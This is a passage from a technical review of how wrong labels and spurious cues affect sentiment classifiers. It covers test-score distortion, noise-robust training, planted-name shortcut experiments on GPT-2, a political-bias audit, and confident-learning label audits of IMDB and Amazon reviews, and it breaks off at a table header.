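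Each of these noisy results comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to find out which answers the models confused, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate the gap. A language model wrote both the messages and the labels, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about crowd workers. *AlleNoise* is better evidence about human mistakes, even though its texts aren't opinions.

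### What wrong labels do to a test score

Wrong test labels lower the score of a good classifier. Suppose a classifier is truly 95% accurate on two classes, and 5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

It therefore scores 90.5%, and a perfect classifier would score 95%. Toner and Storkey give the general formula for *c* classes when each wrong label is equally likely. If *r* is the classifier's true error rate and *e* is the share of wrong labels, the measured error rate is

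*r*(1 − *ce*/(*c* − 1)) + *e*

If a classifier mislabels 5% of examples and a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, its measured error with two classes is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05, or 9.5%, which is an accuracy of 90.5%. With three classes, the same classifier would score about 90.4%. Random label errors shrink the gaps between classifiers but do not change their order. With two classes and 5% label error, a true lead of two points becomes 1.8.

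Label errors in one direction can change how classifiers rank. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, but its labels mark 30% of the negative texts as positive. A classifier that misses 10% of the positive texts and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate, but it scores 80% against these labels. Another that calls 20% of the negative texts positive and makes no other mistakes is only 90% accurate, but it scores 81% because the labels often contain the same mistake. Early stopping based on such labels could also keep a less accurate version of a network.

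For two classes, one formula covers all these cases. Let *s* be the share of texts on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. The classifier disagrees with the label only when exactly one of them is wrong, so

measured accuracy = 1 − *r* − *e* + 2*s*

If a classifier and the test labels are each wrong on 5% of examples, the classifier's true accuracy is 95%. Its measured accuracy is 90% if the two sets of errors never fall on the same examples, 90.5% if they are independent, and 100% if they always fall on the same examples.

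Errors coincide when the same workers, or workers with the same gap in their knowledge, label both the training and the test texts. Suppose the 1,000 headphone reviews serve as a test set, with 80 of the 100 "sick" reviews wrongly marked negative:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Score on workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Treats "sick" as a complaint | 90% | 98% |
| Treats "sick" as praise | 100% | 92% |

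A researcher who trusted these scores would choose the worse classifier. Correcting a score therefore requires both a count of the wrong labels in the test set, such as later audits of IMDB provide, and the classifier's predictions on the mislabelled texts.

In Khan and Misri's experiment, a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. The trained model's answers differed from the gold label on 39.9% of these disputed items and 12.2% of the others. Some of those apparent errors may be correct answers, but the disputed items may also be harder. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of examples in existing language datasets and estimates that language models may perform up to 15% better than their reported scores. Wrong test labels are likely to lower stronger models' scores more, because they cause a larger share of those models' apparent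 errors.

### Training methods that allow for noise

A transition matrix is like a confusion matrix in the Dawid–Skene model, but it usually describes the whole dataset rather than one worker. For the one-sided example, the row for positive texts is (1, 0) and the row for negative texts is (0.3, 0.7).

*Forward correction* applies the matrix to the classifier's output during training. If the classifier gives a review a probability *p* of being positive, the program converts *p* to 0.3 + 0.7*p* before comparing it with the recorded label. Training fits the converted probabilities to the noisy labels, so *p* itself can match the correct ones. Researchers remove the matrix when they use the trained classifier.

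*Backward correction* instead changes the loss, using the inverse of the matrix. In this example, every recorded negative is genuine, but for every 70 of them, another 30 negatives are wrongly recorded as positives. The program therefore counts each recorded negative as 1.43 negatives and subtracts 0.43 of a positive to compensate.

Both corrections need good estimates of the error rates, which researchers can get from a sample with correct labels or let the network learn. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019) had a network learn them from news articles with artificial errors, and the learned matrix had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. Human errors are harder to capture because workers misread "sick" but not "broke", while a single matrix for the whole dataset assigns the same error rates to all texts with the same true label.

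**Robust losses** limit how much any one label can affect training. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log *p*, where *p* is now the classifier's probability for the recorded label. It is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. The absolute error, 1 − *p*, never exceeds 1. With two classes, the absolute errors for the two possible labels also add up to 1. If *L* is the loss on the correct label, the average loss under equal flips is therefore

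(1 − ρ)*L* + ρ(1 − *L*) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*L*

This is lowest for the same classifier that minimises *L*.

However, a robust loss also limits the influence of correct labels on difficult texts, such as a negative label on the sarcastic "Thanks manager" tweet. Toner and Storkey note that models trained with absolute error tend to learn too little from the data, while several compromises between absolute error and cross-entropy still let models fit some of the noise.

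Methods for handling wrong labels have helped modern text classifiers only a little. Zhu and colleagues tried four on BERT, including co-teaching, in which two networks pick out probably clean examples for each other, and a transition matrix built from the true error rates. The best method beat plain BERT with early stopping by less than 4% on random errors, and by less than 1.5% on automatic labels for Hausa and Yorùbá text. No method was consistently best. On the real errors in *AlleNoise*, the best method tested scored 63.7%, the same as ordinary training.

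Methods designed for a particular kind of error may do better. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) gave different weights to different kinds of labelling error and raised F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The task was to find names, such as those of people and places, in text labelled by language models.

### NetAb

Wang and colleagues designed NetAb for sentences that inherit the star rating of a whole review. It has two convolutional networks, an older type of neural network that looks for short sequences of words. The A-network predicts the correct label. The AB-network shares most of its parameters and adds a transition matrix, so that it can predict the recorded label. Training works as follows:

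1. Train the A-network alone for a few passes, while it is still learning common patterns.
2. Take a batch of sentences and train the AB-network to predict their recorded labels.
3. Keep the sentences whose recorded label matches the predicted one, and train the A-network on those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new batches.

Only the A-network classifies new sentences. NetAb calculates its matrix from the sentence, so the error rates can in principle vary with the wording. But if a word is consistently mislabelled, nothing in the method supplies its correct meaning. In step 3, a network that has already learned to treat "sick" as a complaint would keep the mislabelled reviews and discard the correctly labelled ones.

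The researchers trained NetAb and the competing methods on sentences from 2,000 reviews in each of three areas, then tested them on separate sentences with clean labels.

| | Films | Laptops | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 26,889 | 17,578 | 18,393 |
| Test sentences | 1,917 | 473 | 455 |
| Always "positive" | 50.1% | 63.0% | 74.5% |
| Plain convolutional network | 66.7% | 77.4% | 83.3% |
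| Forward correction | 68.6% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Backward correction | 66.5% | 71.2% | 78.9% |
| Co-teaching | 61.5% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| NetAb | 70.5% | 79.3% | 85.9% |

NetAb was the most accurate in all three areas, but it correctly classified only 9 more laptop sentences and 12 more restaurant sentences than the plain network. An older classifier based on counts of words and word pairs came closer to NetAb on laptops, with 77.8% accuracy. The researchers ran the rival noise-handling methods with their default settings, which their designers had chosen for images, so better settings might have narrowed NetAb's lead over them.

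In another experiment, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of correct sentence labels. Accuracy fell from about 80% with no flips to about 50% when half the labels were wrong, at which point the labels carry no information. NetAb remained more accurate than the plain network. Neither experiment used labeling mistakes made by crowd workers.

### Are disputed tweets bad training data?

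Researchers who can't correct doubtful labels might still get better results by removing them. Räbiger (2018), in *Analyzing Crowd Workers’ Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, tested this with 500 tweets about the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, labelled by volunteers at two universities. For each volunteer, Räbiger trained one classifier on easy tweets and another on difficult ones, and treated a higher F1 score as a sign of more reliable labels. He concluded that labels on difficult tweets are less reliable.

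The design makes that conclusion hard to assess. Räbiger scored difficulty by combining annotators' agreement, their labelling time and the certainty of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tweet the label of the most similar tweets in its training data. He then compared the two groups using the same type of classifier, so tweets counted as "easy" partly because that type of classifier could label them with certainty. The test set is also unclear. He describes it as the remaining tweets of the same difficulty, but in his example a classifier trained on 5 of a volunteer's 25 tweets is tested on the other 20, which would include both easy and difficult tweets. If each classifier was tested only on tweets of the difficulty it was trained on, the one trained on easy tweets also had the easier test.

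In *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues ran a larger version with another 3,000 tweets labelled on Mechanical Turk. They counted a tweet as disputed if no label got more than half the votes. Starting with tweets that workers agreed on, they replaced up to half with disputed ones. The classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks texts by class, fell by up to 8%.

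This experiment has the same problem with the test set. It used cross-validation, which splits one collection into parts and tests on each part in turn, so the test tweets became more disputed along with the training tweets. Wrong test labels alone could produce such a drop. Suppose a two-class classifier is 80% accurate on both agreed and disputed tweets, but the labels are wrong for 5% of agreed tweets and 30% of disputed ones. It would score 77% on the agreed tweets and 69.5% on an equal mix, even though its true accuracy is 80% on both sets.

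A fair test would change only the training set and keep a fixed test set with both kinds of tweet. Jamison and Gurevych's filtering experiments came closer to this and showed gains on most tasks, but the tasks did not include ordinary sentiment classification.

Räbiger and colleagues also report that extra votes did not help the classifier. Increasing the votes from four to eight reduced the share of disputed tweets in one set from 33% to 28%, but the classifier's AUC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. But that comparison used only tweets that stayed agreed or stayed disputed as votes were added. This excluded the tweets whose disputes the extra votes had settled, and left only 174 tweets for each run.

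Some of the disputes probably came from careless labeling. Two of the researchers inspected the tweets and found nothing difficult about 327 of the 1,106 disputed ones. Better workers might have agreed on many of those, but dropping every disputed tweet would have discarded them.

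## How sentiment classifiers learn spurious cues

A classifier learns from patterns shared by many texts, which dropping or correcting labels one at a time doesn't take into account. It may treat a name, a phrase or a writing style as a cue, meaning a sign of positive or negative sentiment. Spurious cues get into the data in several ways. Researchers may collect texts in which an irrelevant word happens to go with one sentiment. Annotators may have attitudes that bias their labels, such as a dislike of a political party, or may simply make mistakes that cluster on certain words. The source of a cue matters because correcting wrong labels doesn't remove a cue that came from the choice of texts.

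### Which texts were collected

The film-review classifier in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gave "seagal" a larger negative weight than "failure", presumably because critics disliked many of the actor Steven Seagal's films. As with memorised character names, a random split hides the problem, and the classifier fails only when the association changes, for example if Seagal makes a film that critics like.

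Selecting which examples to train on can create a spurious cue by itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered the CEBaB restaurant reviews to keep only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not. They changed no labels, but a language model trained on the remaining reviews learned to answer "positive" whenever a review mentioned the ambiance.

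Accidental selection is usually milder. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe it with a simple model. Suppose a word occurs equally often in positive and negative texts, but the collection process drops each negative text containing it with probability *r*. The share of positive texts among those that remain is then

1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, 100 positive and 50 negative texts remain, and two-thirds of them are positive. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't change this share, so a larger dataset only makes the false cue look better established.

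For SemEval, Nakov and colleagues removed tweets that contained no words from a sentiment word list, because neutral tweets would otherwise have greatly outnumbered the rest. Suppose 700 of 1,000 tweets are neutral, and 400 of the neutral tweets and 30 of the others contain no listed word. Removing those 430 tweets cuts the neutral share from 70% to 53%, so a classifier trained on the remaining tweets will predict positive or negative sentiment too often. The filter also removes neutral tweets like "The shop opens at nine tomorrow". If "tomorrow" occurs mainly in excited tweets about film premieres among those that remain, the classifier may learn to treat the word as a sign of positive sentiment and label the shop tweet positive. The filter also removes some complaints that contain no listed word, such as "Returned them after a week".

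Filtering sentences by the words they contain can make labels cleaner. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gives each sentence in a Kindle review the rating of the whole review, a method that often mislabels plain statements of fact. But the paper keeps only sentences with words that an earlier classifier had linked to sentiment, and 484 of the 500 sentences checked had the right label. Because of this filter, the dataset probably exaggerates how reliably single words reveal sentiment.

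Film reviews may also contain the reviewer's rating. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a classifier that was 95.9% accurate on IMDB, then used a language model to search for small edits that reversed its predictions. The edits suggested that the classifier relied on ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10", and that it might ignore the rest of a review that contained one.

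A rating in the text of a review, such as "4/10", is real evidence of the reviewer's opinion, unlike a director's name. But IMDB's labels come from the same ratings, so a rating in the text nearly reveals the label. Some of the classifier's accuracy then comes from reading numbers, which doesn't help it classify a tweet that has none. *Seeing stars*, an earlier study of film reviews, avoided this problem by automatically removing explicit ratings from the text.

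Prolific writers are another source of cues. A classifier that sees hundreds of reviews by one harsh critic could learn that the critic's favourite phrases are negative. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews, therefore used fewer than 20 reviews per author in each class, which left 2,053 reviews by 144 people.

In small datasets, some cues arise by chance. If the two classes are equally common and a word occurs in only three texts, there is a one-in-four chance that all three have the same label. *Pruning Non-Informative Text Through Non-Expert Annotations to Improve Aspect-Level Sentiment Classification* (Fang, Price and Price, 2010) gives the example of a reviewer who filmed a daughter's ballet recital and complained about the camera's auto focus. If no other review mentions ballet, a classifier may treat "ballet" as a sign of bad auto focus.

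Fang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers pick out the part of each training sentence that expressed an opinion, and deleted the rest. Accuracy on 587 unedited test sentences rose from 41.7% to 45.8%. The scores are low partly because the classifier had to choose among 45 classes. The gain is weak evidence that the deletions helped, because its *p*-value was 0.15, though the researchers call it significant.

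### Styles and topics as cues

A cue can be a writing style as well as a particular word. Professional critics tend to write more formally than casual viewers and to give lower ratings, so a classifier may learn to label formal writing as negative. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of cue in existing datasets and trained BERT on the modified data.

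For one cue, they inserted "honestly" into GoEmotions comments at a rate that depended on the label: none of the comments labelled neutral, a third of those labelled amusement, two-thirds of those labelled joy and all of those labelled excitement. They then tested BERT on comments with the same pattern and on comments with the pattern reversed, so that "honestly" appeared in every neutral comment and no excitement comment.

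| Planted cue | Texts | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | GoEmotions | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 similar phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | GoEmotions | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| An opening sentence that names a country or a city | GoEmotions | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual style | GoEmotions | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| "Honestly" | Yelp reviews, five ratings | 63.4% | 36.4% |
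| Opinion of a beer's aroma, when the task is to rate how it feels in the mouth | Beer reviews | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The country and city names in the test sets did not occur in training, so BERT had learned to tell countries from cities, not just memorised a list of names. A researcher who looks only for suspicious words could miss this kind of cue.

Reversing a cue completely is a much harsher test than a classifier is likely to face in practice, and natural cues are seldom as strong as the planted ones. The results show that BERT can learn these cues, but they don't measure how often it does so from ordinary data. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models weren't always more robust, but all these models are small by current standards.

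### How few reviews are enough

A classifier can learn a planted cue even if very few training texts contain it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built ActorCorr, a version of IMDB in which a program can swap the actors' names in a review. They cut each review to two sentences, chosen around an actor's name where possible. In a few positive training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with an arbitrarily chosen one, such as Morgan Freeman, and in a few negative reviews with another, such as Adam Sandler. They trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to classify the reviews.

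The planted names appeared in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews (72 reviews, apparently for each name). The researchers tested GPT-2 on about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original name and with each of the two planted names. The table gives accuracy averaged over four pairs of actors.

| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
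|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the sentiment, accuracy fell by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones.

The size of the effect varied a lot between names. Morgan Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 80% to 56%, and Meryl Streep's lowered it from 67% to 16%. Each pair of actors apparently had only one training run at each frequency, so this difference may be due more to variation between runs than to the names.

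With the names in 1% of training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified almost every review whose sentiment contradicted the name in it. With the names in 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, two of the four positive names lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points, and the other two had almost no effect. Any association GPT-2 already had between Streep and good films before this training explains little of the drop, because when the researchers planted the names in only 0.01% of reviews, three of the four positive names changed accuracy on negative reviews by about two points or less.

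Natural cues are rarely perfectly consistent, so Eshuijs and colleagues also planted names that sometimes appeared with the opposite sentiment. When a name occurred in 0.1% of reviews and 80% of those had the matching sentiment, accuracy still fell by 4 points on reviews whose sentiment contradicted the name.

The researchers changed names and left the labels alone, so the experiment involved no annotator errors. It measures how GPT-2 responds to a cue, not how often labelling mistakes create one. Cutting the reviews to two sentences probably made the names more influential, since GPT-2 had little other text to use and was only 77% accurate even with the original names.

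### From name to label inside GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how a planted actor's name changes the prediction. GPT-2 splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. The classifier predicts the label from the last token, so information about the actor has to reach that token to affect the label.

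The researchers used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on a positive review containing the name planted in negative reviews.
2. Run it again with a random name of the same length and gender, and store what each head and MLP produces.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's output with the stored version.
4. Measure how far this moves the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative".

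A large change in the last step means the component helps carry the name's effect. On 200 reviews, the most important components were three attention heads in the last two layers, which the researchers call Label Heads. The strongest of these attended more to the planted name than to random names. A second round of patching showed that the Label Heads depended mainly on the first layer's MLP, and that some later MLPs had a similar role.

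The researchers propose that early MLPs retrieve stored information about the name, and the late heads then carry it to the last token, where it pushes the prediction towards one label. They describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so whatever it stores at the name can't take account of later words. But the final score adds up contributions from many components, and strong words elsewhere can outweigh the name. That would explain why GPT-2 still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly when they contained the negative actor.

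Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much of the effect follows this path by giving the model reviews with a random name and replacing only the path's outputs with those from the run with the negative actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. Putting the actor's real name in the reviews lowered it to 63.5%, so the path accounted for 57% of the drop. On negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, the path accounted for 69% of the gain.

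Disabling the Label Heads provided further evidence, since it reduced the average loss on contradictory reviews from 30 points to 6 but hardly changed accuracy with the original names. The heads varied between training runs, but the path generally ran from early MLPs to late heads. When the name was more common in training, fewer components carried the effect.

### What annotators bring to the texts

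Annotators who write texts can put cues directly into them. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, crowd workers have written many of the sentences. An easy way to contradict "A boy is in a pool" is to write "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every example containing "nobody is" in one such dataset had the label "contradiction". Sentiment annotators usually label texts that others wrote, so they can introduce a cue only through their labels.

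As with shared mistakes, hiring more annotators doesn't remove a bias that most of them have. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) looked for a shared political bias in a model they had trained on Polish political posts from social media. The annotators were 20 psychology students, not crowd workers, and five of them rated each post. The researchers told them to rate the emotion in the text, not their own reaction. The model learned to predict how positive a text was, on a scale converted to 0 to 100.

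In the audit, researchers first gave the model the names of 24 politicians with no other text. An unbiased model should presumably score them all about the same, but the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. The researchers tested whether each politician's party and gender could explain the scores. They gave more weight to politicians mentioned more often in the training posts, which excluded two who were never mentioned and left 22.

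Party and gender together explained 66.5% of the variance in the scores. Randomly shuffling the scores produced a result this strong less than 1% of the time. Politicians from the ruling right-wing coalition scored lowest, about 6 points below those from the largest opposition group, the Civic Coalition.

To find the source, Plisiecki and colleagues trained a second model without the 459 posts that mentioned these politicians, which made up under 6% of the training set. Five predictors can explain roughly a quarter of the variance in 22 scores by chance alone, and the adjusted figures in the table correct for this.

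| Text given to the model | Variance explained, original model | Adjusted | Variance explained, posts removed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 66.5% | 54.7% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| Name in a neutral sentence | 52.0% | 37.0% | 22.4% | None |
| Name in a political sentence | 66.2% | 55.6% | 10.4% | None |

For names alone, the gap between the ruling coalition and the Civic Coalition shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6. Some of the remaining pattern may come from what the model learned before this training, or from posts about people with the same surname, such as the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin of the ruling party's leader. It may also be due to chance, since shuffled scores now matched the result 7.6% of the time. The effect of gender is especially uncertain because only two of the 22 politicians were women.

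The removal experiment suggests that posts naming the politicians caused much of the pattern. It doesn't show that the annotators were biased, because the posts about the ruling coalition may really have been more negative. In that case, the cue came from the choice of texts.

Plisiecki and colleagues reject this explanation because the average rating of the posts about each politician didn't account for the model's scores. But those averages come from the same annotators. If the students had marked down posts about the ruling coalition, the averages should have reflected that bias, so the check counts against both explanations about equally. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind and did not try removing 459 unrelated posts, so some of the change could be variation between training runs.

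The researchers didn't establish a link to the annotators' own politics either. Fifteen of the 20 students anonymously answered two questions about their views. All agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish, but they were divided on whether the government should reduce income differences. If progressive views had driven the ratings, the New Left should have scored well above the far-right Konfederacja. Its estimated score was lower, though both estimates were very uncertain. The researchers suggest that the students may simply have disliked the government.

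The Austrian experiment described earlier gives better evidence of annotator bias because the coders judged identical statements with different party names attached. The Polish audit is more useful as a warning to researchers. Adding a politician's surname changed a text's score by up to about 6 points out of 100, which hardly matters for a single post but could badly distort a study that compares the average sentiment of posts about different parties.

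### Errors that follow a word

Labelling mistakes can turn a neutral word into a cue. Suppose "budget" occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative headphone reviews, so it doesn't predict sentiment. Some annotators read "a great budget pair" as an insult and label 30 of the positive reviews negative. The word now appears in 70 reviews labelled positive and 130 labelled negative, so the log-odds of a negative label for reviews containing it rise from 0 to ln(130/70) ≈ 0.62. If the other reviews are balanced and correctly labelled, a logistic regression that used only this word would give it a weight of −0.62.

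The same 30 mistakes do almost nothing if they fall at random on a larger set of positive reviews, such as 5,000:

| Labels on the 200 "budget" reviews | Positive | Negative | Log-odds towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 errors, all on "budget" reviews | 70 | 130 | 0.62 |
| 30 errors spread over 5,000 positive reviews (average result) | 99.4 | 100.6 | 0.01 |

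If the whole dataset has 10,000 reviews, the error rate is 0.3% in both cases with errors.

If a classifier also uses the rest of the review, its cut-off shifts as it did with one-sided errors, but only for "budget" reviews. When annotators mislabel 30% of the positive "budget" reviews, regardless of what else those reviews contain, the classifier will call a "budget" review positive only if it is at least about 71% likely to be positive, compared with 50.3% if the errors were spread out. Concentrated errors therefore cause mistakes mainly on lukewarm and ambiguous reviews, where wrong labels are also hardest to notice.

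Gardner and colleagues' statistical test can help find such words. For a word that occurs *n* times, with a share *p̂* of those occurrences in texts with a given label, the test calculates

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

where *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information, or 0.5 for two equally common classes. For "budget", *p̂* is 0.65 and *z* is 4.2, which would be strong evidence if one had tested only this word. But a program that tests a whole vocabulary will find some large values by chance. With the strict correction that Gardner and colleagues applied to 28,000 words, *z* has to reach about 5, so "budget" would escape. In a dataset twice the size with the same error pattern, *z* would be 6 and the word would stand out.

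Even then, as with "sick", nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the annotators had made mistakes. "Amazing" would also stand out, and Gardner and colleagues count even its correlation with positive labels as spurious, because a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by one word that could be sarcastic or follow a "not". This standard makes sense for testing whether a model understands language, but it is too strict for sorting ordinary reviews, where Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that using "amazing" helps.

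A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose word patterns that might predict the labels in two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2. The strongest patterns were all lists of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent". They then had a language model rewrite texts to remove 13 of these patterns without changing the sentiment. BERT's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average.

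Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from this that BERT did not exploit the patterns, but it may still have relied on the words. Replacing "superb" with another word of praise should leave a good classifier's prediction unchanged even if the classifier had relied on "superb". The experiment also used only one model and one training run. It is poorly suited to finding rare cues, because the researchers looked for patterns in samples of 5,000 texts, and a name as rare as those in ActorCorr would occur in only about 15 texts per sample.

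## Finding and correcting mislabelled examples

Rechecking every label costs about as much as labelling the dataset again, so researchers usually use a program to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Most of these programs train a classifier and flag texts whose recorded labels get a low probability. This works well for careless mistakes. But a classifier that has learned a false cue also gives low probabilities to correct labels that contradict the cue, so automatic cleaning can remove the texts that would have corrected the classifier.

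### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, proposed a method that ranks suspicious labels and also estimates how many are wrong. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the texts into parts, usually four. Train the classifier on three parts, use it to calculate class probabilities for the fourth, and repeat until every text has probabilities from a classifier that never saw its label. These are called out-of-sample probabilities.
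2. Set a threshold for each class. For "positive", this is the average probability of "positive" among the texts labelled positive.
3. Build a table of given labels against likely labels. A text's likely label is the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes counts, and if it reaches none, the text stays out of the table.
4. Flag the texts whose given and likely labels differ. Rank them by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class.

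The first step matters because a network can memorise a wrong label and then give it a high probability. In symbols, the threshold for class *j* is

*t*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) Σ *p*ⱼ(*x*)

where *p*ⱼ(*x*) is the out-of-sample probability that text *x* belongs to class *j*, and the sum runs over the *n*ⱼ texts with that label. Here is the method applied to six invented reviews:

| Review | Given label | Probability of positive | Probability of negative | Likely label |
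|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely sound, worth every penny" | Positive | 0.96 | 0.04 | Positive |
| "Light and comfortable" | Positive | 0.94 | 0.06 | Positive |
| "Broke in a week, I want my money back" | Positive | 0.10 | 0.90 | Negative |
| "The bass is sick" | Positive | 0.20 | 0.80 | Negative |
| "Terrible, I returned them" | Negative | 0.10 | 0.90 | Negative |
| "Well, they're headphones" | Negative | 0.40 | 0.60 | None |

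The threshold for "positive" is (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.10 + 0.20)/4, or 0.55, and the threshold for "negative" is (0.90 + 0.60)/2, or 0.75. The counts are:

| | Likely positive | Likely negative |
|---|---|---|
| Given positive | 2 | 2 |
| Given negative | 0 | 1 |

"Broke in a week" is first on the list, with a margin of −0.80, and is mislabelled. "The bass is sick" is second, at −0.60, but its label is correct. The classifier wrongly treated the slang "sick" as negative. "Well, they're headphones" reaches neither threshold, so the method does not flag it, which seems reasonable for an ambiguous review.

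The program estimates the error rate by scaling each row so that it adds up to the number of texts with that given label. The second row becomes 0 and 2, so the program estimates that two of the six labels are wrong, although only one is clearly wrong.

Using a separate threshold for each class helps when a class is rare. Suppose a classifier seldom gives "negative" a high probability, so the threshold for that class is only 0.40, while the threshold for "neutral" is 0.80. A tweet labelled neutral, with probabilities of 0.50 for neutral and 0.45 for negative, then counts as likely negative, even though the classifier gives neutral the higher probability.

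Northcutt and colleagues proved that under certain conditions confident learning finds every label error, even if the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class and not on its wording. The proof therefore doesn't cover workers who misread "sick" but understand "broke".

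### How many labels are wrong in IMDB and Amazon Reviews?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to find likely label errors in ten well-known datasets, two of which contain sentiment labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each flagged text, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three chose it. For the Amazon dataset, the researchers left out two-star and four-star reviews and checked a random sample of the flagged reviews.

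| | IMDB test set | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by workers | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Majority for the recorded label | 585 | 268 |
| Majority for another label | 173 | 302 |
| No majority | 552 | 430 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The 2.9% for IMDB is the 725 reviews that failed the check. But workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of them, or 0.7% of the test set. The other 552 may be ambiguous, or the workers may have been careless.

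Carelessness evidently caused some of the disagreement among the first group of workers. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) had the flagged reviews rechecked by workers who had passed a test, came from six English-speaking countries and were regularly given hidden questions with known answers. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on IMDB and from 0.01 to 0.56 on Amazon. The new workers upheld 769 of the 1,310 IMDB labels, agreed on a different label for 183 and reached no majority on 358, which lowers the estimated error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%. On Amazon, about half of the sampled labels failed the new check, compared with 73% in the first, which lowers the estimate from 3.9% to about 2.7%.

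The recheck isn't definitive either. Its workers spent an average of at least 12 seconds on each review, about half the time needed to read one, though the original workers averaged only five. When experts labelled 100 of the reviews without seeing earlier answers, their labels matched the new workers' on 72 and the original workers' on 52. The two rounds found similar numbers of clear errors in IMDB, but only 105 reviews were judged clear errors both times.

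The labels in both datasets come from reviewers' star ratings, so none of these figures measures how often crowd workers misread a text. One IMDB review labelled positive concludes that "the form was good, but the content pretty horrible". The reviewer must have given the film at least seven out of ten, perhaps by mistake. To give the review the same label, a crowd worker would have had to read it and choose "positive".

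The figures are also minimum estimates, because nobody checked the 23,690 IMDB reviews that the program did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues did have experts examine a sample of unflagged pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The experts found problems with 16% of those labels, compared with 41% of the flagged ones, which suggests the true error rate was nearer 20% than the 6% found by checking only flagged pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and many of its pictures fit more than one, so the unflagged IMDB reviews probably have far fewer label problems than the unflagged pictures, as a proportion.

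The study also found that label errors can reverse the ranking of classifiers. It tested this only on pictures, where correcting the errors left the overall rankings largely unchanged. Two ImageNet networks swapped places only after the researchers removed enough correctly labelled pictures to raise the share of originally mislabelled ones from 2.9% to about 9%. On IMDB, a classifier that is 96% accurate on the recorded labels disagrees with 1,000 of them, and the 173 clear errors can explain at most about a sixth of those disagreements.

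### Does the ranking rule matter?

Chong and colleagues used a simpler rule than confident learning. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the training reviews and ranked the test reviews by the model's cross-entropy loss on their recorded labels. They then had workers check the reviews with the highest loss, as many as confident learning had flagged.

| Method | IMDB labels that failed, of 1,310 | Amazon labels that failed, of 1,000 |
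|---|---|---|
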